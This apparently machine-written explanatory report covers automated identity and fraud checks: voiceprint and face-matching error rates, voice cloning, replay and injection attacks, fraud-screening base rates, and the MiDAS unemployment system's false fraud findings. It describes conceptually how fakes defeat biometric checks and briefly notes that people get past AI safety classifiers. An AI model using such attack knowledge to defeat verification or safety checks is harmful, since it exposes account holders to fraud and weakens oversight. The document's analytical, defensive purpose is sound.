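# Why institutions adopt fragile AI-based verification, and what they do once it is broken

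## How automated identity and fraud checks work, and how they fail

Automated verification checks use software to decide whether a person, document or claim is genuine. Banks use them on the telephone to compare a caller's voice with a stored model of the account holder's voice. Tax offices and benefit agencies use them to match a selfie to the photograph on an identity card, or to pick out suspicious claims from a very large number. Online platforms score advertisers in a similar way. Checks that rely on machine learning have spread through all of these institutions since about 2013.

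Many automated identity and fraud checks failed. Outsiders fooled some with recordings, synthetic speech or fabricated faces, while others wrongly marked large numbers of honest people as fraudsters. Some institutions switched the check off, some added a defence, and some carried on as before. Their reasons included cost, convenience and who bears the loss, as well as the technology. Developers of AI models now face a similar choice, because people also get past the automated classifiers they rely on to stop their models from giving dangerous help.

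A few error rates recur in the arguments about all of these systems, so the mechanics come first.

### From sample to decision

To enrol in a bank's telephone voice check, for example, a customer speaks for a while, and the software turns the recording into a voiceprint, a stored mathematical model of that person's voice. It does this through feature extraction. In current systems, a neural network reduces the recording to a list of numbers (an embedding) that depends as much as possible on the speaker and as little as possible on the words, the handset or the noise on the line. On a later call, the same network converts the new speech into a second list, and the software computes how close the two lists are.

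Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, call the result of comparing two voice recordings a soft decision. It is a score that rises with the similarity of the recordings. The system then makes a hard decision, accepting the caller if the score reaches a threshold and rejecting the caller otherwise.

One common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, if one thinks of them as arrows *a* and *b* in a space of many dimensions:

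s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when two arrows point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical range for two genuine recordings of one speaker at 0.6 to 0.8. The score stays below 1 because no two samples are alike. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the authentication standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this variation as the reason for having a threshold. Unlike a password, which either matches or does not, a voice or face only comes close to matching, so somebody has to decide how close it must be.

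Face checks follow the same steps. A person opening an account from home has usually not enrolled before, so the check uses the photograph on their identity document as the reference and their selfie as the new sample.

Fraud screening automatically scores claims, transactions or advertisers for likely fraud. The institution first trains a model on past cases that it has already sorted into honest and fraudulent, rather than enrolling one person. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the companion rules for establishing who a new user is, recommends checking how long a phone subscription has existed, whether a postal address is a known virtual PO box and how quickly transactions follow one another. A screening model combines such facts about a case into a risk score, and the institution flags every case above a threshold.

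NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the institute's tests of face recognition software, warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person. Developers choose their own scales (0 to 1, 0 to 100, even 300 to 10,000), and a threshold that suits one version of an algorithm may not suit the next. The operator sets the threshold as a matter of policy, perhaps to meet a security target or just to limit how many cases human reviewers must check.

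### Two error rates and one threshold

Any such system makes two kinds of mistake. The false match rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts when the impostor makes no effort to imitate the target. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine users whom the system rejects. For faces, NIST measures both from pairs of photographs, at a fixed threshold *t*:

FMR(t) = different-person pairs that score t or more ÷ all different-person pairs

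FNMR(t) = same-person pairs that score below t ÷ all same-person pairs

The different-person pairs should be of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity. Otherwise the test is too easy.

Both error rates depend on the same threshold, *t*, so moving it to lower one rate raises the other. In a hypothetical test, a laboratory compares 10,000 same-person pairs and 10,000 different-person pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts 100 different-person pairs and rejects 100 same-person pairs, so both error rates are 1%. At 0.6, it accepts only one different-person pair, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but rejects 500 same-person pairs, or 5%. Only a better algorithm or better samples can lower both rates at once.

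In this example 1% is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system's performance in one number. Bonastre and colleagues use it while acknowledging that international standards have deprecated it and that it gives an incomplete picture. A security-minded operator would also seldom run the system at that threshold. According to Temoshok and colleagues, operators usually choose a strict threshold, since a genuine user who fails can try again or prove their identity some other way. Their standard therefore requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, but only recommends a false non-match rate below 5%.

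If a bank takes a million calls and 1,000 of them come from impostors who make no effort at imitation, a system at these limits stops practically all of the impostors but also turns away 5 per cent of genuine callers, or 49,950 customers. About 98 of every 100 rejected callers are genuine. Staff who handle the rejected calls therefore have good reason to expect an honest, irritated customer, which makes them less likely to catch an impostor.

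Face recognition systems usually can't adjust their threshold to the person in the photograph, so error rates at a given threshold can differ between demographic groups. In one of NIST's examples, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. That figure comes from one-to-many search, in which software compares one photograph with a whole database. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to find a false match. This accounts for only a small part of the gap; the algorithm was also much worse at telling East Asian women apart. For one-to-one checks at enrolment, NIST now requires that no demographic group's error rate be more than 25% worse than that of the whole population.

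Products also differ widely. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 systems that match a selfie to an identity document, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all of the department's minimum requirements. Three had false non-match rates above 50%, meaning they rejected more than half of the genuine users in the test. A researcher at the test facility suggested that configuration or image-processing problems might explain why some systems did so badly, so some of these failures may be fixable.

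### Why a low false match rate is weak evidence against imitation

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 means that the system wrongly accepts about one in every 10,000 attempts by people using their own voice or face on somebody else's account. The testing standards call these zero-effort impostor attempts, and Temoshok and colleagues set their limit for attempts of this kind. The rate does not measure how often a thief who has prepared would be accepted.

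Of 1,000 impostor calls, a system with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 admits 0.1 on average. If the impostors use a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, and it passes half the time, the same system at the same threshold admits 500. That pass rate is plausible, since Hong and colleagues measured rates between 43% and 83% for three cloning programs against a verifier with the same false acceptance rate of 0.01%.

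Repeated tries widen the gap further. The NIST standard allows up to five consecutive failed biometric attempts, or ten if the system has a defence against fakes that meets the standard, before the system must impose a delay. If every try were independent, a clone with a 50% chance of passing each one would get in within five tries 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), while the zero-effort impostor would get in about 0.05% of the time. Successive tries with one clone are not independent, so 97% is too high.

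Impostors can improve their chances of passing a selfie match without forging anything, by choosing a victim who is demographically similar to them. In the Homeland Security test of selfie matching, the median system's error rate was 11 times higher for such impostors, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable false match rates under that condition, according to Biometric Update. Shufti, a supplier with a good result, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000, compared with a general rate below 1 in 10,000.

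Bonastre and colleagues explain the effect through the distribution of scores. Ordinary impostors score low and genuine users score high, and the threshold is set between them. Imitations score between the two groups and overlap with genuine users, so a threshold that separates ordinary impostors from genuine users well may still accept some imitations. Raising it far enough to exclude the good imitations would also exclude many genuine users. On a research dataset from 2019, a voice system's equal error rate rose from 2.5% to more than 50% when the most effective synthetic speech replaced ordinary impostors.

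They caution that most calls to a real system come from genuine callers, so a test made up of the best attacks may look too pessimistic. This is right about the average call, but it is less reassuring for someone with a large account and recordings of their voice online, because criminals don't choose their targets at random.

Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for allowing biometrics only a limited role. The first is the neglect of active impersonation. Biometric comparison is also probabilistic, while other methods are deterministic, so an attacker who gets most of a voice right may be accepted, though getting most of a password right would gain them nothing. They also point out that biometric characteristics are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass, often without the owner's knowledge. Techniques for revoking a stolen biometric record,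 as an institution would revoke a password, exist but are not widely available. Storing these records centrally also creates privacy risks.

The standard therefore allows US government services to use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator that the user has, and requires them to offer every user a non-biometric alternative. It prohibits voice comparison.

### Attacks on the sensor and attacks on the data stream

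An attacker can get a convincing fake into a verification system in two main ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows or plays the fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a recording, to a real camera or microphone. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds fake images or audio into the data stream, bypassing the camera or microphone. A European technical specification of November 2024, available through iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, places the injection between capture and feature extraction, where the attacker's sample replaces the one the user's device should have supplied.

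Liveness detection is the usual defence against presentation attacks. It tests whether a sample comes from a live person who is present at the time, not whose face or voice it is. Active systems ask the user to do something, such as turn the head, while passive systems only analyse the image. Temoshok and colleagues require a defence of this general type for face recognition and recommend that tests show it letting through fewer than 7% of impostor presentations. That limit is far looser than 1 in 10,000, but it is more relevant to deliberate attacks.

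Liveness detection also compares a score with a threshold, so it too can accept attackers and reject genuine users. Homeland Security tested 18 systems, six active and 12 passive. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system, from the company Paravision, met the department's limit for accepted attacks. It let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. An institution that used this system before a face matcher with a 5% false non-match rate would wrongly reject roughly 11% of genuine users (1 − 0.94 × 0.95, if the two errors are independent).

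Injection attacks are harder to deal with. NIST notes that comparing the face in the video with the face on the document does not help, since the forger has made them match. Liveness detection offers partial protection because the attacker must produce a fake that gets into the stream and looks alive. NIST considers even this not sufficient for all cases and regards every form of remote identity proofing as vulnerable in some way, including video calls with a human agent. It requires additional checks for signs that the video comes from a genuine sensor and for traces of forgery in the submitted images.

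Testing has lagged behind. The established international standard for presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107, does not cover injection, so a product can pass a test under it without anyone having tried to inject a fake. The European specification was an attempt to fill this gap. ISO's counterpart, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

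### Fraud screening and the base rate

Fraud screening can fail badly even when nobody is attacking it. Fraud is rare in most programmes, so a system that catches most dishonest people and wrongly flags only a small share of honest ones can still flag more honest people than dishonest ones.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraud and flags 5% of the honest claims. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones, so about 15% of its 58,500 flags are correct. An official could describe this model as "90% accurate" even though, as a claimant might point out, more than four in five of its flags are wrong.

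In general, if *p* is the share of fraudulent claims, *c* the share of fraud that the model catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The base rate *p* matters as much as the model's quality. The table keeps the number of claims at one million and varies the other assumptions. All figures are illustrative.

| Case | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Fraud missed |
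|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% fraud, 90% caught, 5% of honest claims flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| Higher threshold: 60% caught, 1% of honest claims flagged | 6,000 | 9,900 | 38% | 4,000 |
| Original threshold, but only 0.1% fraud | 900 | 49,950 | 2% | 100 |

A higher threshold spares about 40,000 honest claimants but lets 3,000 more frauds through, and most flags are still wrong. The last row shows the same model applied to a different population, where its flags are almost worthless. An agency can end up in this situation without noticing if it buys a screening tool because of its results elsewhere, or moves it from a high-risk group of claims to all claims.

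The harm done by false flags depends on what the agency does next. If a caseworker reads each flagged file, 49,500 honest people face a delay and the agency pays for the reading. At an hour per file, 58,500 flags would take one full-time caseworker more than thirty years. If a flag stops the payment or triggers a demand for repayment, the agency saves that labour and wrongly flagged claimants bear the consequences. NIST expects the effectiveness of fraud checks to vary with the data, the technology and, above all, the applicant population. It requires identity services to give people who fail such a check a way to resolve the problem, and recommends referring those who fail remotely to a trained human referee.

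Fraud screening is also harder to evaluate than face or voice matching. A laboratory can test face matching on photographs it knows show the same person, but an agency does not know how many of the claims it never investigated were fraudulent. A figure like "90% of fraud caught" is therefore an estimate, usually based on the kinds of fraud earlier investigators looked for.

### Broken checks and the responses to them

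A check is broken once someone has publicly shown that it fails often enough to defeat its purpose. It can fail by accepting impostors, as a voice system does when cloned voices regularly pass it, or by marking honest people as frauds, as a screening model does when most of its flags are wrong and people lose money over them.

A journalist or researcher can demonstrate in an afternoon that a fake gets through. One success does not show how often fakes get through, but a method that other people can repeat is a serious problem for any check that protects money, whatever its average performance. False accusations tend to come to light more slowly, through complaints, audits and court cases, because each claimant sees only one decision and may well take it for an isolated mistake.

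An institution can respond to a broken check in three ways. It can retain the check without material change, patch it by adding a defence or limit, such as a liveness test or a rule that a voice match alone cannot release a payment, or withdraw it from service. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a check has been retained or patched. A bank that responds to a public demonstration by mentioning "additional layers of security" may have added something or may be describing what it already had.

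A patch that stops more fraud can also reject more honest people, as nearly every added test does. Withdrawing a check is not necessarily safer. A bank without a voice check still has to identify its callers, and may well fall back on knowledge-based authentication, which relies on the birth dates, PINs and security answers that criminals had learned to collect long before they could clone a voice.

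## Before 2017: why banks and tax offices adopted voiceprints

Banks and tax offices adopted voiceprints mainly to replace knowledge-based authentication, such as PINs and answers to security questions. These needed no special equipment, but checking them took time on every call, honest callers forgot them, and criminals could obtain them.

*The Quest to Replace Passwords* (Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, 2012) compared 35 ways of logging in to websites and judged security questions probably the least secure. It cites a 2009 experiment in which 17% of acquaintances whom users would not have trusted with a password guessed the right answers within five tries. Websites also tend to ask the same few questions and to store the answers in readable form, so a thief who steals one company's records can use them at another. Large data breaches made this worse. According to Biometric Update's *Nuance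 voice biometrics solution hits milestone*, a manager at Nuance Communications, the leading supplier of voice checks, named breaches as one of two main reasons the technology spread.

Nuance offered buyers both more security and a more pleasant call. It claimed a 50% improvement in accuracy for the new version it launched in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Nuance launches updated voice biometrics platform*. Biometric Update's *90% of smartphone users eager to use voice biometrics* describes a survey Nuance published of more than 900 smartphone users, in which 85% were dissatisfied with existing checks and 90% were eager to use their voices instead. Nuance had a product to sell, but the dissatisfaction was probably real.

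### The Australian tax office's 75,000 hours

The Australian Taxation Office began offering voice checks in September 2014, after a smaller trial. In its first system, callers identified themselves by repeating a fixed phrase, "In Australia my voice identifies me". A second system, added in April 2015, built the voiceprint from an ordinary conversation with an agent and checked the caller's voice while they talked. Nuance, which supplied both systems, counted more than 760,000 enrolments by mid-July 2015. Enrolment was voluntary, and callers who declined still answered identity questions on every call, according to the office's *Privacy notice voice biometrics*.

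The main practical argument for the project was the time it would save. CIO Australia reported that the office received about 7.2 million calls a year, that agents had to verify the caller's identity in about 76% of them, and that this took 75,000 hours. Converted to seconds:

75,000 × 3,600 ÷ (7,200,000 × 0.76) ≈ 49 seconds per checked call

The average over all calls is 37.5 seconds. If a full-time employee works 1,650 hours a year, 75,000 hours is the work of about 45 full-time employees.

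The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Nuance gave the same 75,000 hours but nine million calls, 75% of them with a check, which works out at 40 seconds per check. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of Contact Centres* (2014) put the number of calls answered at around 7.7 million in 2013–14 and 7.0 million the year before, closer to CIO Australia's figure than to Nuance's. It is also unclear whether the 75,000 hours were agents' time alone, as Nuance said, or agents' and customers' time combined, as CIO Australia said. If it was combined, each check took only about 25 seconds. But calls from enrolled repeat callers became 40 to 45 seconds shorter, which fits the agents-only reading better.

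GovTech Review, in *ATO extends voice authentication to its mobile app*, described the 75,000 hours as a potential saving. Achieving it would have required every caller to enrol and the voice check to take no agent time. The actual saving was much smaller. By February 2018 the office had 3.4 million voiceprints, had used them for 4.8 million verifications and had cut the average inquiry by 48 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*. If every verification saved 48 seconds, the total was 64,000 hours over more than three years, or about a quarter of the projected annual rate. Even this is probably too high, because some of the verifications were in the office's mobile app, which involved no agent.

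The same figures imply only 1.4 verifications per voiceprint. Most people seldom call the tax office, so many who enrolled made little use of their voiceprint. Banks have more to gain because their customers probably call more often.

Customers liked the system anyway. Nuance, the supplier, reported in its case study *Australian Tax Office deploys voice biometrics* that 60% of survey respondents preferred voice to any other method and only 9% wanted security questions alone.

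### HSBC and the fingerprint comparison

HSBC made bolder claims. On 19 February 2016 it announced Voice ID for its UK telephone customers and fingerprint login for its mobile app, and said the two would serve 15 million people. "Like a fingerprint, our voice is unique," said Warren Buckley, HSBC's head of contact centres. The software would check more than 100 identifiers, including how fast a customer spoke and the shape of their larynx, and Buckley promised that it would work even if the customer had a cold. Francesca McDonagh, the bank's UK head of retail banking, called the body "the most secure form of password technology", according to Retail Banker International's *HSBC to roll out voice and touch ID system in UK* (2016).

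The new checks were available to 15 million customers. Three years later, HSBC UK said 1.6 million were actively using Voice ID.

The security of a voiceprint depends on how often the software confuses one person with another. Every voice may well be unique, but the software has only a few seconds of telephone sound to work with. Bonneau and colleagues quote estimates of the confusion rate in bits, where each extra bit halves the chance that a blind guess succeeds. The table converts their figures into odds and adds a random four-digit PIN for comparison.

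| Check | Bits | Chance that one blind guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Typical security question | at most about 10 | 1 in 1,000 or worse for the defender |
| Voice | 11.7 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Fingerprint | 13.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Random four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Iris | 19.9 | 1 in 980,000 |

By these estimates, a voice was better than a security question, but an impostor was three times as likely to match a voice by luck as to match a fingerprint or guess a PIN. The real gap between voices and PINs may have been smaller, because many people choose predictable PINs and voice software was improving.

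A unique voice can also be copied. In 2017 a customer's twin brother got past HSBC's voice check by mimicking him, as IBTimes UK reported in *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*. But HSBC later assured customers on its *Voice ID* page that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice".

HSBC gave no error rate in its announcement, and Nuance gave none in its accounts of the Australian project. The numbers they published were counts of customers and identifiers, and times in seconds.

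### Who pays for fraud

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, had studied how banks handled an earlier technology, the cash machine. His 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* compared the rules in the United States and Britain. US banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault, and told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them.

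Anderson was advising customers who were suing the banks, so he was not neutral, but the official estimate of the error rate moved toward his own guess of 1 in 10,000. In 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the estimate rose in stages to 1 in 34,000.

US banks had spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson concluded from this comparison that we should expect trouble when one party can protect a system and another suffers if it fails. A comparison of a few countries cannot prove this, since their banks also differed in other ways, but the mechanism is plausible. Moore and Anderson argued similarly in *Economics and Internet Security* (2011) that systems often fail because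 the organisations defending them do not bear the full costs of failure. The fraction that the institution does bear is its loss share.

This explains HSBC's decision only in part. Britain had already reversed its position on cash-machine fraud, as Lippard (2007) noted in *The economics of information security*, so a British bank in 2016 could not count on blaming its customers as it might have in 1993. HSBC therefore had a financial reason to be careful, yet it launched the check with very strong claims. A misdirected refund could cost the tax office money, but the harm from exposed tax records would fall mostly on the taxpayer.

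A more cynical possibility is that banks adopted voiceprints partly to shift liability to their customers. Anderson argued in *Liability and Computer Security* that banks use security mechanisms for this purpose as well as to reduce risk. A bank that believes nobody can copy a voice can reject the claim of a customer who says "that wasn't me". HSBC's announcement contains no sign of such a plan, and the convenience of the new check is enough to explain why the bank wanted it.

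### Buyers who could not judge the product

Even a bank that pays for every loss needs to be able to tell good security products from mediocre ones, and Anderson found in 1993 that very few banks had the expertise to do so. Banks also could not easily learn from one another, because there was almost no public information about how security systems failed. In aviation, by contrast, investigators publish the cause of a crash and the whole industry learns from it.

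In 2001 Anderson explained the consequences with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. In the model, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000. A company that makes a secure product has the same problem if its customers can't tell that it is secure. Anderson added that managers in doubt often buy from a well-known company because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

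Nuance was the leading company in voice verification. In 2012 it had 23 million of the world's 28 million voiceprints, according to a count by the research firm Opus Research (Biometric Update, *Opus Research recognizes Nuance for voice biometrics solutions*). In 2014 Nuance claimed about 45 million (Speech Technology, *Opus Research*), while Miller (2014) counted just over 56 million worldwide in *Voice Biometrics Census & Forecast*. These figures put Nuance's share at about four-fifths in both years.

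HSBC also cited an "independent report" by Opus on the advantages of voice when it launched voice authentication. Opus's independence was limited, since suppliers, including Nuance, provided the information for its 2014 census (Opus Research, 2014), and Nuance distributed Opus's *Voice Biometrics Census* on its own website. Opus also gave two different figures for the financial sector's share of deployments in 2014, 41% in *HSBC Rolling Out Voice and Fingerprint Based Authentication to 15 Million Customers* (2016) and 32% in a 2015 conference presentation.

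HSBC cited a finding that voice was quicker and easier than "PINs, passwords, security questions and even physical tokens". CIO Australia's article on the tax office used the same list but described voice as a more effective *security* solution than all four, with no measurement to support the claim. Both passages may well come from the same promotional material.

Anderson's account of uninformed buyers thus fits the two cases better than his account of liability. Nuance's market share may still have reflected better software, and the tax office did run a trial before the full launch. But most callers in an ordinary trial are genuine, so the buyer learns only how fast the check is and how often it rejects honest people. The buyer has to pay someone to attack the system to learn how well it resists imitation.

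### Convenience, security and ease of deployment

Bonneau and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't assume anyone was careless or badly informed. They rated the 35 schemes on 25 benefits, grouped into usability (nothing to remember, for example), deployability (a negligible cost per user) and security (resistance to phishing). No scheme matched passwords on every benefit while beating them on at least one. Anyone who replaces passwords therefore gives something up, which they call a Pareto equilibrium. The paper won a Test of Time award in 2026. Gardner (2026) reports that deployment costs and users' dislike of carrying extra devices still hold back the alternatives.

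Only biometric schemes left users with nothing to remember and nothing to carry. Voiceprints suited telephone banking well because every caller already had a microphone. Deployment was also easier for the tax office because it could buy the system through Optus, the telecoms company that already managed its network.

The drawbacks were also known. Two years before the Australian launch, Bonneau and colleagues assumed that computer-generated speech aimed at a particular victim would defeat a voice check. They also assumed that any sensible system would ask for a different phrase each time, since an attacker could otherwise play back a recording. The tax office's first system and HSBC's both used a fixed phrase. HSBC told customers that Voice ID could help to detect recordings, but a fixed phrase still makes a thief's task easier, because one good recording contains the whole phrase.

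Still, the buyers were replacing PINs and security questions, and voice was not clearly worse than the questions. In the 2012 ratings, both were vulnerable to targeted impersonation, phishing and leaks from other organisations, but voice did somewhat better against repeated guessing. Its disadvantage was that customers cannot change their voice after a leak, as they can a security answer. The ratings were for websites and apply imperfectly to telephone calls, where an agent may notice something odd.

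The paper also says that biometrics specialists tend to concentrate on naturally occurring false matches and neglect intelligent attackers, which is relevant to what buyers heard.

### Copying other institutions

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become more alike as the field takes shape. Some of the pressure to conform comes from regulators and some from professional norms. Managers who cannot tell what works also copy organisations that seem to be doing well.

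A later empirical study, *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, found that uncertainty makes organisations more likely to copy what many others do, but no more likely to copy what has worked well. If this held for voice checks, they could have spread quickly with little evidence that they stopped fraud.

HSBC was not the first bank to use voice recognition. Barclays had offered it to private-banking customers since 2013, and the American bank USAA had introduced it in 2015, as Zillman (2016) noted in *HSBC Wants Its Customers to Embrace 'Biometric Banking'*. When HSBC launched its service, Opus Research commented that the train "has clearly left the station". The other reason given by the Nuance manager who credited data breaches was that a few innovative organisations had reassured the rest by using the technology and sharing their results.

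Other banks described the product in similar words. AIB NI's *What is Voice ID?* told customers that the system recognised over 100 features of a voice that was unique "like your fingerprint". The bank had them say "My voice is my password", the phrase HSBC used. *Voice Identification*, from the private bank C. Hoare & Co., also mentioned over one hundred characteristics and compared the voice to a fingerprint. Much of this similarity may come from a shared supplier rather than imitation. As early as 2015, iTnews's *ATO to bring voice biometrics to mobile app* described Nuance's software as analysing over one hundred characteristics.

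The tax office fits less well because, according to Nuance, no Australian organisation had deployed voice biometrics in this way before. It did become an example for others. Its project won a regional business award in 2016 (Stevie Awards, 2016), and by 2018 the Department of Human Services was using voice checks for callers to Centrelink, Australia's benefits service.

It is hard to prove that institutions copied one another, since call centres everywhere had the same expensive problem and might have chosen the same solution independently. But early adopters were more likely to share their successes than their failures. They could report shorter calls and rising enrolments within months, while a successful impostor might go unnoticed, and a bank that did notice had little reason to announce it.

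### A break-even model

A simple model shows when a voice check pays for the institution and when it pays for everyone. All the figures below are illustrative. Let

- *c* be the amount that the check saves per call,
- *a* the share of calls that are attacks,
- *d* the increase in an attacker's chance of passing, compared with the old check,
- *L* the loss from each successful attack, and
- *s* the loss share, the fraction of that loss that the institution pays.

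The check adds an expected loss of *a·d·L* per call, of which the institution pays *a·d·L·s*. The institution is better off keeping the check as long as

c > a · d · L · s

and its limit, the attack rate at which it breaks even, is *c* ÷ (*d·L·s*).

Suppose a voiceprint check saves £0.50 per call, the cost of 45 seconds of an agent's time at £40 an hour. Suppose it also raises an attacker's chance of passing by 0.5, and each successful attack costs £5,000, of which the bank pays half. The check then saves the bank money if the share of calls that are attacks is below 0.50 ÷ (0.5 × 5,000 × 0.5) = 0.0004, or 4 per 10,000. When all losses are counted, the limit is 2 per 10,000. Between these limits, the bank keeps a check that costs society more than it saves.

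If 3 in every 10,000 calls are attacks, for example, a million calls include 300 attacks, and 150 more of them succeed than under the old check. The bank saves £500,000 in staff time, but the extra thefts cost £750,000, split equally between the bank and its customers. The bank therefore gains £125,000, while its customers lose £375,000. A manager who looks only at the bank's accounts will call the new check a success.

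The lower the loss share, the wider this range becomes:

| Loss share | Bank's limit, attacks per 10,000 calls | Limit with all losses counted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 25% | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 |

Lawmakers can narrow it by changing who pays, as Britain did in 2024 with rules on reimbursing fraud victims.

The limit of 2 leaves out the time callers save. If 45 seconds are worth 20p to a caller, the total saving is £0.70 and the limit rises to 2.8. Counting victims' distress and lost time would lower it again.

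The result depends on *d*, which can be negative. If thieves with stolen personal data got past security questions 60% of the time, and past a voice check only 10% of the time, *d* was −0.5, and the new check reduced fraud as well as costs. Something like this may have been true in 2014, when convincing voice clones were hard to make. In that case, adopting voiceprints would have been reasonable at any loss share. If better cloning later let thieves pass the voice check 80% of the time, *d* would become 0.2 and the bank's limit would be 10 attacks per 10,000 calls. The time saved per call would not change, so the problem would not show up in the call centre's own performance figures.

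The attack rate would also change, because criminals move to whatever check has become easiest to beat. The bank may be slow to notice this. Anderson observed in 1993 that banks which turned complainants away and kept no central record of complaints could not monitor fraud patterns properly.

Finally, the model leaves out the cost of switching. Anderson's 2001 paper describes how customers become locked in to a technology when replacing it is expensive. A bank that drops its voice check must pay for a replacement, retrain its staff and write off its existing enrolments, so it may keep the check well beyond the formula's limit.

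## 2013 to 2022: automated fraud screening in welfare and unemployment benefits

While banks were enrolling voiceprints, welfare and unemployment agencies were automating the search for fraudulent claims. When their systems failed, it was mostly by accusing honest people, who had to repay money or go without it while they contested the accusations. The fullest record comes from Michigan, where the lawsuits lasted almost a decade.

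### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. According to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the aims were to pay only people entitled to benefits, handle claims faster and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff.

Legislators had also heard large claims about fraud. The US Department of Labor estimated that the agency overpaid 7.2% of its benefits in 2009, or $266.4 million. An executive of the Michigan Chamber of Commerce testified that about $143 million had gone to people who fraudulently collected benefits while working. The legislature's own fiscal analysts attributed only $25.9 million to fraud, about a tenth of the overpayments, according to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015).

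A fraud case usually began when an employer and a claimant reported different wages. Employers often reported a total for the quarter, while claimants reported weekly, so the agency divided the employer's total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a claimant has no work until mid-February, then earns $1,000 a week for the last six weeks of the quarter. Averaging assigns them about $460 ($6,000 ÷ 13) for every one of the 13 weeks, so their truthful reports of no wages in the earlier weeks look like lies.

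Metro Times reported a similar case involving an IT specialist. She started her job on 14 February 2014, but the agency's records showed her earning from the start of January. The agency demanded that she repay about $2,200 in benefits and pay $9,000 in penalties, until an administrative judge dismissed the fraud claim.

After flagging a case, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as intentional fraud. Certain answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. State law set a penalty of two to four times the overpayment for fraudulent misrepresentation, but the software could not tell a deliberate falsehood from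 a mistake.

Some claimants never saw the questionnaire because the agency sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer used. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff in the case, had stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014 and a year later found that she had committed fraud, because she had not answered. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread, which was careless but is very weak evidence of fraud.

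Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued payment demands and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency garnished wages if the refunds did not cover the debt.

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS applied fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, Fast Enterprises, coded. Anyone at the agency could have read the rules and seen that they treated a failure to respond as fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 also averaged incomes and used no machine learning. By Charette's account, more than 20% of the people who received its letters owed nothing or much less than the letters claimed.

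### How human review disappeared

The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that an examiner review the decisions MiDAS suggested, rather than that the process be fully automated. Even this would have somewhat favoured the computer's suggestion, since an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive, and to offer fewer innocent explanations on the questionnaire. But it wanted the form to tell claimants what they were accused of, how much they might owe and that they had to reply. The agency's new form told them none of this. Its multiple-choice answers were easy for MiDAS to process, and the system, which usually issued its findings at night, could now take a case from flagging to collection without anyone looking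 at it.

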